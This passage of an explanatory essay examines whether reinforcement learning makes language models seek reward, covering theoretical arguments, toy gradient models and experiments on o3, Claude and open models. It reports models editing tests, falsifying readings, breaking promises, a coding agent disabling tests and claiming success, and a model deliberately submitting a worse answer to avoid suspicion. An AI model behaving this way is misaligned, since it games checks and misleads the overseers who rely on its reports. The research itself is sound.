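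This is correct as long as the three always coincide. On real tasks they often don't, because graders make mistakes. Suppose a coding task has 100 tests, three of which wrongly reject correct code. A model whose only goal is to write correct code passes 97. A model whose goal is to pass the tests, and which can work out what the faulty ones accept, passes all 100. Given enough attempts, the updates will reinforce whatever earned the three extra passes.

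Even then, the updates may not make the model want reward. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, by Mallen and Shlegeris, suggests that a low score on a faulty test might instead lead the model to believe that its developers want hard-coded answers. The model would still be trying to do what the developers want, so it should stop hard-coding answers if they convinced it that this wasn't what they wanted.

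For selection to favor a model that seeks reward, the model also has to be good at getting it. *Physics of RL* (2026), an essay that studies the selection argument with a simple mathematical model, assumes that the reward-seeking model is intelligent enough and can infer what the grader rewards. It also ignores penalties for long reasoning. A weaker model might spend half its answer speculating about the grader, guess wrong and score worse than a model that had simply practiced the task.

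### The argument that Turner withdrew

In 2022 Turner gave another reason to doubt that training would produce a model whose main goal is reward. Such a goal would probably have to form early, and an agent early in training doesn't know that reward exists. By the time Turner's trash robot learned about reward, it would already care about trash. People likewise value their friends long before they learn, if they ever do, that the brain has a reward system.

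Turner imagined the robot working in a blue room. We don't expect it to think, "If putting trash away will lead to the wall being blue, I'll grab the trash," and then to become obsessed with blue walls. Turner asked why we should expect it to think this way about reward.

Language models learn about reward in pretraining, so a thought about it can occur in their first attempts, and the updates can then strengthen it. Turner withdrew the argument in 2025 and admitted to not having understood this about language models in 2022.

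Turner now thinks models that optimize reward are more likely than they seemed then, and gives two other reasons. Pretraining text contains the stereotype that smart AI systems are always after reward, and a model that sees itself as a smart AI might act that way. Giving language models priorities also turned out to be easier than Turner had expected, and sometimes takes only telling them what to prioritize. Turner still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't turn a model into a reward optimizer in the strict sense.

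The retraction removes a reason to think training couldn't produce a reward-seeker, but a model can know about reward without acting on that knowledge. Someone can know how their electricity meter works and never think of it when they switch on a lamp. For an update to strengthen reward-seeking, the model has to act on a belief about its grader in at least some of its attempts, and those attempts have to score higher than the others.

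### Different motives with the same score

Mallen and Shlegeris accept much of the selection argument but also give the strongest reply to it. In their account, a motive gains influence to the extent that the behavior it causes leads training to strengthen it. They call this the motive's fitness. In their example of a coding model, seeking reward is very fit, but so are a desire for long-run power and a patchwork of narrower drives. They call a model with the desire for power a "schemer" and one with the patchwork a "kludge." If all three motives earn the highest possible score, the score can't determine which one emerges.

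How strongly training favors some motives depends on how the model pursues them. Suppose a model wants a high number in the log file where the program records its rewards. If it gets that number by passing tests, training will strengthen the motive. If it instead edits the log without changing the reward that the optimizer uses, the edit will not strengthen the motive.

Mallen and Shlegeris place reward-seekers in a wider family, the fitness-seekers. These want influence over what the finished model does, or something that leads almost directly to that influence, such as reward. *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), from the AI safety research organization Redwood Research, describes several kinds. One wants a high reward for the whole episode. Another wants only the rewards that follow its current action, and gives later ones less weight. A third wants its developers to deploy it, whether or not that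 brings reward.

When an episode has a single score at the end, as is usual for language models, the model that cares about the whole episode and the one that cares about its current action behave identically, but the model that wants to be deployed can behave differently. Suppose developers credibly offer a high reward for doing something harmful, which Redwood Research calls an honest test. A model that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then retrain it, while a model that wants to be deployed should refuse. Redwood Research concludes that if reward-seekers are plausible, the others are too, and that there is no special reason to think reward-seekers are the most likely. The selection argument therefore supports the prediction that a model will try to do well in training more strongly than the narrower prediction that it will want reward.

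Honest tests also show that reward is only part of the selection process. Developers examine a model before they release it, and if they dislike what they find, they change the training and try again. With this step included, a model that strictly seeks reward is no longer the most likely to be selected, because it misbehaves for reward in the tests and reveals its motive. But the same step could favor models that want to be deployed and are good at hiding their motives. Mallen and Shlegeris expect it to favor the intended motives only if developers can reliably identify the bad ones.

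### What decides between equal scores

The most obvious influence on whether a model comes to seek reward is what it was like before reinforcement learning. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026) shows how a small advantage at the start can grow.

Suppose a model can approach a task in one of three ways. In 10% of attempts it tries to help the user, in 5% it tries to please the grader, and in the other 85% it does something useless. The helpful and grader-pleasing attempts both score 1, and the useless ones score 0. As in the two-answer network, each approach has a score inside the network that determines its probability. The average update to that internal score is:

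update = step size × probability of the approach × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.15. With a step size of 1, the internal score for helping rises by 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 and the one for pleasing the grader by 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.0425. Both earn the same reward, so helping gets the larger increase only because the program samples it more often. This makes helping more common, and its next increase is again the larger of the two. By the time 95% of attempts succeed, about 86% are helpful and 9% are aimed at pleasing the grader, so helping has gone from twice as common to about ten times as common.

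If the starting figures had been reversed, pleasing the grader would have won. The calculation uses average updates, but real training also involves chance. In Geodesic's simulations with small batches, two equally good options that started with equal probability often ended with very different probabilities, because whichever one the program happened to sample more early on got ahead.

A behavior that earns more reward can eventually replace one that was more common at first. Geodesic also considers a model that can honestly solve only 80% of its tasks but can cheat successfully on all of them. If cheating is rare enough at first, the model learns to solve the tasks honestly, then switches to cheating with more training. Developers who stop early could therefore get an honest model from a grader that favors cheating. Something like this probably happens already. Mallen and Shlegeris think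 many current models finish training without some of the cheats that would have earned reward, because the models never tried them.

Mallen and Shlegeris list several other influences, which don't all favor the same motive:

- Simplicity favors reward-seekers and schemers, because one goal that applies everywhere may take up less of the network than a long list of habits.
- Speed favors habits, which need less reasoning. It also favors seeking reward over scheming, since a schemer has to work out each time why reward serves its larger plan.
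- Numbers favor scheming, because a huge variety of long-term goals would all give a model a reason to earn reward. One reader objected that such counting proves nothing without an account of which goals networks find easy to learn.
- Disuse favors seeking reward over scheming. If a schemer never does anything in training except earn reward, the part of it that wants something else may wither.

Nobody has a reliable way to add these up. The order of events could matter too. If a grader catches a model cheating a few times early in training, the model may stop cheating and never discover a subtler version that the grader would have missed. Mallen and Shlegeris concede that if training depends heavily on such accidents, their approach won't predict much.

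### Why varied tasks may favor one general motive

A model trained on only one kind of task can get by with habits specific to that task. Developers train language models on many kinds of task, which may be the best reason to expect these models to seek reward.

Suppose a model has learned to pass software tests and to write essays that a reward model scores highly. It is then trained on a new task, summarizing legal contracts, for which it has no habits. If it can guess what the grader will check, trying to satisfy the grader will produce a decent summary on the first attempt, and the update will strengthen that general motive. The same thing can happen on each unfamiliar task, whereas a habit of writing certain kinds of test-passing code is strengthened only by coding.

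Mallen and Shlegeris compare this with pretraining, in which a model mostly learns general patterns of language because these help it predict many texts. A reader replied that language models also memorize some training text word for word, and that bigger models seem to memorize a larger share. Those memorized passages are a bit like a kludge.

Turner had noticed in 2022 that training on varied tasks might produce reward-seeking. If a model trained on both mazes and sonnets, for example, both tasks might strengthen thoughts about reward, while only the mazes would strengthen skill at mazes. Turner added that the same training would select just as strongly for an agent that simply did both activities, so variety alone needn't produce reward-seeking.

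The number of different graders may matter more than the number of tasks. Mallen and Shlegeris point out that developers might use thousands of tasks but only a handful of ways to score them. A model could then do well with one habit for each kind of grader. Højmark and colleagues nevertheless expect further training to encourage reward-seeking, because keeping track of the grader works on so many tasks. They found that versions of o3 sided with the grader more often as training went on.

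### A toy model of the race

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into equations. It sorts a model's attempts into those in which the model reasons about getting reward and acts on that reasoning, and those in which it doesn't. For one environment, meaning one kind of task with its grader:

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

Here p is the chance that an attempt is reward-seeking, S is the average reward of those attempts, and L is the average reward of the rest. L stands for local skill, meaning habits that work in this environment but may not help elsewhere. Each of the three depends on a trainable number through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + e^−z), which turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1.

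Suppose that only one attempt in 100 is reward-seeking at the start, but that such attempts do much better, so that p = 0.01, S = 0.8 and L = 0.3. The gradients for the numbers behind p and L are:

- for seeking, p × (1 − p) × (S − L) = 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.5, or about 0.005
- for local skill, (1 − p) × L × (1 − L) = 0.99 × 0.3 × 0.7, or about 0.21

Training therefore initially reinforces local skill about 42 times as strongly as reward-seeking. Reward-seeking attempts score far better, but they are so rare that training seldom has one to reinforce, while 99 attempts in 100 give the model practice at doing the task the ordinary way.

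We can hold S at 0.8, which changes little here because so few attempts practice seeking. By the time local skill has also reached 0.8, the chance of a reward-seeking attempt has risen only from 1% to about 1.02%. After that, ordinary attempts score better, and further training makes seeking rarer. The model never becomes a reward-seeker in this environment, even though seeking began with a large advantage.

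Suppose the model trains on many such environments at once, and that the tendency to seek reward carries over completely between environments while local skill doesn't carry over at all. Training's pushes toward seeking reward then add up across environments, while each local skill still has to develop separately.

| Number of environments | Chance of a reward-seeking attempt when local skill reaches 0.8 |
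|---|---|
| 1 | 1.02% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 20 | 1.8% |
| 40 | 9% |
| 50 | over 99% |

The change is abrupt because, as reward-seeking becomes more common, training has more examples of it to reinforce, and ordinary attempts become too rare for local skill to catch up. The tipping point is at about 45 environments. If only one attempt in 1,000 were reward-seeking at the start, it would be at about 440. *Physics of RL* also reports that a tendency that starts out rarer needs more variety to become dominant, and the relationship is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. The pattern also held in simulations where the environments differed from one another, as long as seeking helped on average and carried over at least as well as local skill.

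These figures depend on strong assumptions. The equations classify every attempt as either reward-seeking or not, and represent the tendency to seek reward as a single quantity in each environment. They let both kinds of attempt reach a perfect score with enough practice, and they add up what carries over from different environments. They also assume that ordinary improvement at the task doesn't improve reward-seeking attempts. *Physics of RL* acknowledges that this last assumption probably understates reward-seeking, since a reward-seeking model can still use what it knows about programming.

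Other assumptions make seeking look stronger. Local skill may carry over to new environments better than the example assumes. One reader pointed to arithmetic, which is useful in many environments and has nothing to do with reward. Thinking about the grader also takes effort, which the equations leave out. Most importantly, the example assumes that reward-seeking attempts score 0.8 at the start and the others 0.3. If a model already knows how to do its tasks and the graders are accurate, thinking about the grader may add nothing. S and L would then be equal, and the gradient for seeking would be zero in every environment, however many there were.

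*Physics of RL* proposes to measure these quantities in small language models. Researchers would first use supervised training to make a model reason about reward fairly often, and choose tasks where such reasoning helps. They would train copies of the model on one environment each and check whether the habit spread to other environments. They would then train on several environments together to see whether reward-seeking could become dominant even if it started out rarer.

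## Experiments on whether language models seek reward

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, ran one of the early direct tests. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024), Denison and colleagues trained Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded cheating, starting with flattery and moving on to more blatant kinds. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. By Turner's count, it did so in 8 of about 33,000 trials.

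Turner takes this as support for the prediction that trained models won't care to tamper with their reward. It is fair evidence, because the earlier tasks had pushed the model toward cheating and it still almost never tampered with its reward. But a model could also pursue reward without editing the code, by giving whatever answer it expects to score best, and counting edits wouldn't detect that. Turner accepts this and says we don't know how to test reliably why a model acted as it did.

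### What models write about their graders

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can search that reasoning for thoughts about graders. In March 2026 OpenAI published such a study of its o3 model. The study used checkpoints (copies of a network saved partway through training) from a stage of reinforcement learning that was meant to build the model's abilities and came before any safety training.

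Many of the tests were scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, the model has to record readings that exceed a limit, and can falsify them to avoid a penalty. In another, it gets an impossible programming task and can falsely report success. Over this stage of training, the share of answers in which the model recognized such a scenario as a test of its alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no such scenarios.

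A broader habit, which OpenAI calls metagaming, also grew, even on hard engineering problems. Metagaming is any reasoning about scoring or oversight that isn't part of the scenario given to the model. In one transcript, the model wrote that "we only care about grade for this conversation." It also began using words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for whatever might be judging it.

In the scenario with the falsified readings, metagaming rose steadily while the amount of reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise. Metagaming also depended on the consequences of the model's score. The model's reasoning about being evaluated increased greatly over training when it learned that a high score on a quiz would block its release, but not when it learned that a low score would.

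Written reasoning is poor evidence of a motive. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that it should do something to get higher reward: it might be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating claims about AI from its pretraining text, seeking reward as a means to something else, or valuing reward for itself. A model's reasoning also may not match its behavior. In a scenario about a safety survey, reasoning about reward increased during training, but the rate of misbehavior ended close to where it started.

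The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist objects to the category of metagaming. One person who writes a task may expect the model to reason about how it will be graded, while another who writes nearly the same task may intend grading to play no part in the scenario. The model receives only the text of the task, which may not show what the writer intended. This is a reasonable objection to treating metagaming as misconduct, and OpenAI agrees that metagaming isn't harmful in itself. The objection matters less for the upward trend, because each checkpoint was tested on the same scenarios.

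Later training changed metagaming unevenly. Between the last of these checkpoints and the released o3, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% of answers in the scenario with the falsified readings, and misbehavior fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3% in the impossible programming task, and it rose from 23.5% to 54.5% in the quiz. OpenAI could not tell whether the large drop in metagaming meant that the model had better motives or that it had stopped writing such thoughts down.

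### A hint that contradicts the instruction

Researchers can learn more when the grader rewards something other than what the user requests. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* tests checkpoints of the same model on a very simple case. The user asks for an even number, but a hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number will earn the reward, so a model that gives an odd number has followed the hint.

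However the researchers worded the instruction, the late checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3. To test whether models follow the hint simply because it is conspicuous, the researchers renamed the reward. The model didn't follow the hint when the reward was labeled as something to avoid, such as "cost" or "loss", but followed it more and more as training went on when the reward was called "score" or "grade". The researchers also wrote the hint in Brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language. The late checkpoint decoded the hint by reasoning alone and followed it.

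To check whether the model had mistaken the hint for the real instruction, the researchers told it that following the hint would be misaligned and that they didn't want it to. The late checkpoint still sometimes followed the hint. It also sometimes followed it when told that doing so would lead a person to review its reasoning. In some of these cases, it concluded that the threat was a bluff because nobody could read through such a large dataset.

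Readers disagreed about what this model was seeking. One thought it must be close to wanting reward for its own sake, because a schemer would be foolish to reveal itself for so little gain. The author replied that the model had so far been trained only for ability and had little reason to think that getting caught would have bad consequences. A schemer might correctly expect nobody to order expensive retraining over an odd number. The model's reasoning was also so long and tangled that it could support nearly any interpretation. The author concluded that "we can't tell what it is", which seems right.

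A rise on any one such test is only weak evidence that a model seeks reward more in general. Højmark and colleagues ran the early and late checkpoints on five kinds of tests in which the grader's wishes were available in the prompt or the model's workspace, including one with even and odd numbers. The early checkpoint sided with the grader more on two, the late checkpoint did so on two others, and they tied on the fifth.

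A capable model may also recognize the conflict as a test and give the answer it thinks the testers want. GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, tended to side with the grader when the conflict appeared in the user's message. When a short added label prompted it to think about the task's purpose, it instead tended slightly to side against the grader.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues, a team from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what the model believed beforehand by training it further on invented documents, instead of stating the conflict in the prompt. The documents looked like ordinary news articles, style guides and academic papers, but described a world in which, for example, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to Python code that builds lists with comprehensions instead of loops. They never showed a model acting on what the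 grader rewards, so the model couldn't just copy an example.

One such belief isn't enough, because a model that learns that the grader likes comprehensions may conclude that users like them too, and write them to please the users. The researchers ran into this problem in early trials, when they trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then gave it documents in which European law required comprehensions. The model reasoned that the leadership must support the law, and wrote comprehensions.

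The solution was to give each model two opposite beliefs. In one copy, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In a second copy, the grader prefers loops and users prefer comprehensions. Each preference had about 4,600 documents behind it, with the two sides matched in length. The researchers then gave both copies the same programming tasks and calculated:

grader gap = share of answers with comprehensions in the first copy − share in the second

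The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows users, and about zero if it follows neither. For example, if 90% of the first copy's answers use comprehensions and 20% of the second's do, the gap is +70 percentage points. The team ran similar comparisons with two other neutral choices of coding style, and with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law in place of the users.

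To check the method on models with known targets, the researchers trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified each copy's target correctly. The copy trained to please the grader, for instance, had a gap of 81 points in the grader's favor when the grader and users disagreed.

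The results were less clear on three other sets of tasks, where the copy trained to please users slightly favored the grader on average. The team thinks this copy had learned its role poorly, partly because the original model already favored the grader. That is plausible, but it means the method is better for detecting how a model has changed than for identifying whom it favors most.

### Training a model to cheat

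The team also tested two open models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to edit the files containing the tests instead of solving the problems. If this trick was all they had learned, documents about comprehensions should have affected them no more than they affected the original models.

The average grader gap rose from 33 to 86 points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. This agrees with Redwood's separate observation that gpt-oss-120b took to cheating more strongly. Since the documents never mentioned editing tests, the training seems to have taught a more general habit of acting on beliefs about the grader. This supports the idea, discussed in the previous section, that a tendency to seek reward can carry over from one task to another.

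### Does the tendency grow with training?

In the main experiment, Højmark and colleagues trained 36 copies of each of four o3 checkpoints. The 36 copies covered every pairing of authorities, all three coding styles and both directions. They tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks. They measured the gaps in log-odds so that they could compare choices that were common at first with ones that were rare. On this scale, a rise from 50% to 73% counts about the same as one from 88% to 95%.

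On average, later checkpoints sided with the grader more often against each of the three other authorities. Their choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so the model was not simply becoming more responsive to any document it read. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results were mixed on some others. For example, the gap between grader and users probably shrank on programming tasks that also contained an ethical dilemma.

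The choice between a loop and a comprehension for building a list matters little, so the researchers also tested honesty. To finish one task, the model needed an editing tool, but a supervisor would grant the necessary access only if the model promised never to use that tool. In one version, the model believed that the grader rewarded finishing the task and that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were swapped.

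| What the model believed | A model that follows the grader | A model that follows the leadership | Early checkpoint broke its promise | Late checkpoint broke its promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Breaks the promise | Keeps it | 40% | 87% |
| Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Keeps the promise | Breaks it | 24% | 9% |

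Both checkpoints favored the grader, but the gap grew from 16 points at the early checkpoint to 78 at the late one. A similar gap appeared in the scenario with the falsified readings. In one transcript, the late checkpoint's reasoning included both that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a failure and that the grader would only run the tests. It still broke the promise.

The late checkpoint broke its promise 87% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded finishing, but it had done so about as often before reading any documents, so that information had little effect. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty lowered the rate to 9%.

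This works like the devaluation test for rats. A model with a fixed habit of finishing tasks should have broken its promise equally often in both copies. The late checkpoint passed this part of the test, but the result can't show whether it valued the grader's approval as an end in itself or as a means to something else.

The researchers considered other explanations for the rise. The late checkpoint mentioned the invented facts more often in its reasoning, so it might just have remembered them better. But the average gap still grew when the researchers counted only answers in which the model recalled the facts correctly. This check is limited because it included very few answers from the early checkpoint. The rise also remained when they compared answers with similar amounts of reasoning.

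Højmark and colleagues acknowledge other limits that are harder to remove. The rise comes from one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks, and these checkpoints lacked the safety training that OpenAI gave the released o3. Training on invented documents might also change a model in unintended ways. If the method finds no gap in a new model, that could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that training on the documents didn't work.

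They also expected reward-seeking to rise. The method using documents showed a rise, while the tests that stated the grader's wishes in the prompt did not, and they count this difference in favor of the documents. A reader who didn't share their expectation would have less reason to prefer the method. The best independent support comes from the models whose training the researchers already knew about.

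### Signs inside the network

A model can also think about its grader without writing about it. Anthropic has looked for this in its models' internal activity and reported the results in system cards, its published reports on each model's abilities and safety. Højmark and colleagues summarize several of the findings. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of the training episodes sampled, even when the prompt didn't mention grading and the model didn't write about it.

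Researchers studied Claude Fable 5 with linear probes, which are simple formulas that read information from a network's internal activity. The probes showed that the model distinguished environments that were easy to exploit for reward from those that were harder to exploit. This distinction grew over training, as did the model's unwritten reasoning about graders. When researchers altered the internal activity to counteract the model's representation of a grader, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

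That last result is the most informative, because a representation that merely accompanied good answers could disappear without affecting the score. But thinking about the grader can also help a model whose only goal is to do the task well, by reminding it what a complete answer needs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) points out that these findings show awareness of graders and don't directly measure reward-seeking.

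An incident with Claude Mythos, another Anthropic model, is more suggestive. The model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It was clearly reasoning about how somebody would judge its work. One incident can't show how often it reasons this way, or whether it cared about the score itself.

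### Do these models meet Turner's criteria?

Turner's conditions, set out earlier, are that a model reliably chooses reward over the task, learned to do so through ordinary reinforcement learning, and tries to influence the reward signal itself.

The 87% for broken promises is above Turner's threshold of 70%, but it doesn't measure how often the model would give up its task to get the reward, because breaking the promise let it finish the programming task. The experiments on coding style don't measure this either, because the program works in either style.

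The task with even and odd numbers comes closer, because a model that follows the hint fails to do what the user asked. Across the tests Højmark and colleagues designed to bring out reward-seeking, a language model judged that o3 checkpoints had aimed their final action at the grader in 39% to 42% of transcripts. Those rates are well below 70%, and not all of the tests posed Turner's choice.

The o3 results meet the second condition much better. Nobody told the checkpoints to maximize reward or trained them on examples of models doing so, and their tendency to side with the grader increased during a real training run. But Turner also made a stricter prediction, which would require evidence that the behavior doesn't come from training on text about badly behaved AI. None of these experiments provides that evidence, because all the models were pretrained on ordinary text.

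The evidence on the third condition is thin. When o3 checkpoints could run commands, they searched for grading scripts and similar files in a quarter to a third of attempts on the tests for reward-seeking, but reading a grader doesn't change the reward. Redwood's models did learn to edit the tests that determined their reward, which arguably meets the condition. In a later check, though, after training on the invented documents, gpt-oss-120b edited the test file in only 2% of attempts and Kimi K2.5 in 13%.

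No model in these experiments meets all three conditions, so the experiments don't refute Turner's prediction. But someone worried about broken promises would still want to know if a model puts satisfying its grader above its developers' wishes, even if it would never tamper with its reward.

### Reflex or pursuit?

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Yet nostalgebraist, who uses Sol almost daily to write and design software, can't recall seeing it cheat. A model that looked for a grader in every conversation would be nearly useless, because it would spend most of its effort pursuing scores that didn't exist.

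In 2026 nostalgebraist proposed dividing the effects of reinforcement learning into reflexes and pursuit of reward. A reflex is something a model does regardless of what it learns during a conversation. A model that is pursuing reward tries another way of getting a high score when one fails. nostalgebraist argues that the faults people notice in everyday use are almost all reflexes, and that pursuit appears mainly when a task looks as though somebody will grade it.

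The verbal habits that many users dislike in Claude Fable 5 are one example of a reflex. Its developers presumably rewarded these habits because they expected people to like them. If you tell Fable that they annoy you, it can explain why they don't work on you, and then it repeats them. A model trying to please you would stop. Fable is much like a rat that presses a lever for food it no longer wants.

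The comparison has a weakness, which nostalgebraist partly recognizes. The judge that scored Fable in training may have checked only for certain phrases, regardless of their effect on the reader. A model that wanted to satisfy that judge would keep using them even if the reader complained. To tell whether Fable uses the phrases by reflex or to satisfy the judge, researchers would have to change what Fable believes about the judge.

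nostalgebraist supports the other half of the argument with an informal comparison. When asked to improve a piece of work repeatedly, with a numerical score after each attempt, Claude fixated on the number and found ways to raise it that missed the point. Claude did much better work when given the same scoring guide only as a description of what was wanted. nostalgebraist compares this to a person who plays for marks in an exam but doesn't treat a job that way, and says the idea still needs a proper test.

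Bronson Schoen of Apollo Research, who worked on both the metagaming study and the experiments with opposite beliefs, replied that the argument was "empirically wrong". Schoen thought it relied too heavily on one person's experience, since other users regularly see models cheat on ordinary programming work. Schoen also cited the experiments with opposite beliefs as evidence that models adapt to what they think the grader will reward.

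Schoen also disputed the explanation for Sol's good behavior. nostalgebraist had found it striking that training on graded problems made Sol better at open-ended software design without making it seek a score there. Schoen replied that companies probably train models on design work as well, using other models to write the grading criteria and apply them. If so, Sol's good behavior in design discussions may have less to do with any distinction between graded and ungraded work.

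Schoen and nostalgebraist disagree less than it appears from their exchange. nostalgebraist answered that the experiments had already been convincing on that point, and that the argument was about when models pursue reward, not whether they ever do. Schoen thought this claim was more reasonable and much weaker than the one the original essay had seemed to make.

The experiments support part of each position. The late o3 checkpoint changed its behavior when its beliefs about the grader changed, and a reflex would not change that way. But the researchers mostly used short programming problems, which resemble exam questions even when the prompt doesn't mention a grade. In samples of real use, OpenAI confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of internal conversations with Codex, its coding tool, and 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns. Those figures suggest that such reasoning is rare in ordinary work, though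 they leave out any reasoning the models didn't write down.

Another reader suggested that the deciding factor is how long a model works without supervision. The reader had left a coding model running for hours with orders to make several hundred tests pass. It reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests and written the expected answers into the code for 10 others. Long unsupervised jobs often also have a visible target, so everyday experience can't separate the two explanations. Researchers could separate them by giving the two copies with opposite beliefs the same job in four versions, short or long and with or without a score, and seeing which versions widen the gap between the copies.

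## How each account changes predictions about a model's goals

Whether a model wants reward matters most when we have to predict what it will do in a situation its training didn't cover. Under the incentive account, we only have to work out what would earn the model reward and expect it to do that. Under the reinforcement account, we need more information, such as which attempts the program sampled, what the high-scoring ones had in common, and what the network already knew. The two accounts often lead to different predictions, and in a few cases we can compare those predictions with what happened.

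### An agent that ran past the coin

The moved-coin experiment mentioned near the start comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021). In the video game CoinRun, the agent starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles. It gets a reward of 10 only for reaching the coin. During training, the coin was always beside the wall at the right end. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

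Anyone who expected the agent to do whatever earns reward would have predicted that it would go to the coin. They could still defend the incentive account by supposing that the agent wanted reward but wrongly believed the reward was at the wall.

A further test makes this explanation unlikely. The agent was trained with PPO, which also trains a critic to predict reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. If it had been acting on the critic's predictions, it should have stopped at the wall or come back to it. It reached the wall 114 times and kept running right every time. This is better evidence against the incentive account than the agent's behavior when the coin was moved, though it comes from a small network that was not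 trained on any text about reward.

The reinforcement account didn't predict that the agent would run to the right either. In training, moving right, reaching the wall and reaching the coin all went together, so the agent could have learned any of them. The account does suggest changing the levels as a remedy. A larger reward for the coin would not have helped, because every attempt that reached the coin also went right. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behavior. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a separate paper that repeated the experiment, spread the coins over the rightmost 20% of each level, which was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

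Success rates alone can misleadingly suggest that an agent has a partial interest in coins. In another repetition, *CoinRun* (2023) reports that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of levels, while a program that just chose randomly among three rightward moves got it in 55.50%.

A second game gave a similar result without hiding where the reward came from. The agent collected keys to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though half the keys were useless. An agent that wanted reward and understood the game would not have gone out of its way for the spare keys.

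### A robot that finds its reward button

Turner's trash robot is a harder case because it learns that its trainer's button produces reward. The incentive account predicts that the robot will press the button as soon as it learns this, and that a smarter robot will press it sooner. If so, the trainer would have to guard the button for as long as the robot existed.

On the reinforcement account, much depends on whether the robot has ever pressed the button in training. The updates would reinforce an accidental press, as with the cleaning robot described earlier, so the riskiest time may be early on, when the robot moves about clumsily and understands very little. If it has only ever earned reward by tidying, it might later understand the button and still not press it. But if training has strengthened thoughts about reward, the robot might press the button once it understands it.

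Nobody seems to have run this experiment with a robot, but two results from language models come close to it. Anthropic's model, which had practiced other kinds of cheating, almost never edited its own reward code. The models that Redwood Research trained on programming tasks did learn to edit their tests, and those edits had earned reward during training. Both results fit the reinforcement account's prediction better than the general claim that models will seize control of their reward.

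Redwood Research describes a more direct version of its honest tests. Developers would give a model full control over its weights and training process inside an isolated container, and see whether it sets its reward to the maximum. A model that cares only about its current reward should do so. A refusal would be harder to interpret, because the model might suspect that the developers will interrupt it and train it not to maximize its reward this way. If they do train against failures, they may only teach the model to disbelieve the next test.

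### A model that nobody is grading

The incentive account doesn't clearly predict what a chatbot will do after training. Redwood Research concedes that it is unclear how a model would behave if it sought only the current episode's reward and there was none. It might act as though it were still in training, since it can't rule that out. Developers might also keep training it on real work, in which case some of its answers would still earn reward. So even a model that wanted only reward could keep working normally.

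The reinforcement account predicts that a network will keep its old habits in familiar situations, but it predicts much less about unfamiliar ones unless we know what the network has learned. Good work when no grader is present is therefore consistent with either account.

Changing what the model believes about grading is more informative. The investigation *why do models task game* looked at why several language models score well by unintended routes. Whether DeepSeek v4 Pro did so depended on its beliefs about oversight, the grader's ability and whether partial success earned points. A crude habit wouldn't depend on such beliefs. A model like this might behave differently if it were convinced that nobody would check its work, so its record under supervision is an uncertain guide to how it would behave without supervision.

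The forecast also depends on how much work the model thinks its reward covers. Redwood Research points out that a model scored after one small programming job has little time to do anything drastic to raise that score. If the model treats months of deployment as one episode, seizing power becomes a more plausible way to score well. A reward-seeker monitoring a copy of itself would probably report the copy's misbehavior, since covering it up would bring no reward, whereas a schemer with a long-term plan might protect the copy.

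A model's goals may also depend little on reward. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* reports that most of Gemini's safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, which is further training on example answers. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other models or later versions of Gemini. Still, anyone predicting those traits from Gemini's rewards alone would probably do badly, whichever account they used.

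### Two ways to train a deceptive model

A common argument is that models will become deceptive because they get reward when people approve of their actions, and people can be fooled into approving. Models will take advantage of this "so they can get more reward", as Ringer puts it. The argument assumes that models want reward, so Ringer replaces it with two other arguments.

In one, people give high scores to some deceptive answers by mistake, and the updates make such answers more common. Suppose a coding assistant says that it ran the tests when it didn't. If the raters can't see which commands it ran, this reply may score higher than an honest one, and the false claim can spread the way the goblins did, even if the assistant doesn't want anything.

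In the other case, training produces a model that chooses its actions to serve an internal goal that correlates closely with the raters' scores. The goal might be to look competent, to stay in use, or even to score highly. Whatever the goal is, the model deceives people when it expects deception to help achieve it.

These two mechanisms lead to different predictions about the assistant, and they call for different remedies.

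| | Raters reward deceptive answers by mistake | Training instills a goal that deception serves |
|---|---|---|
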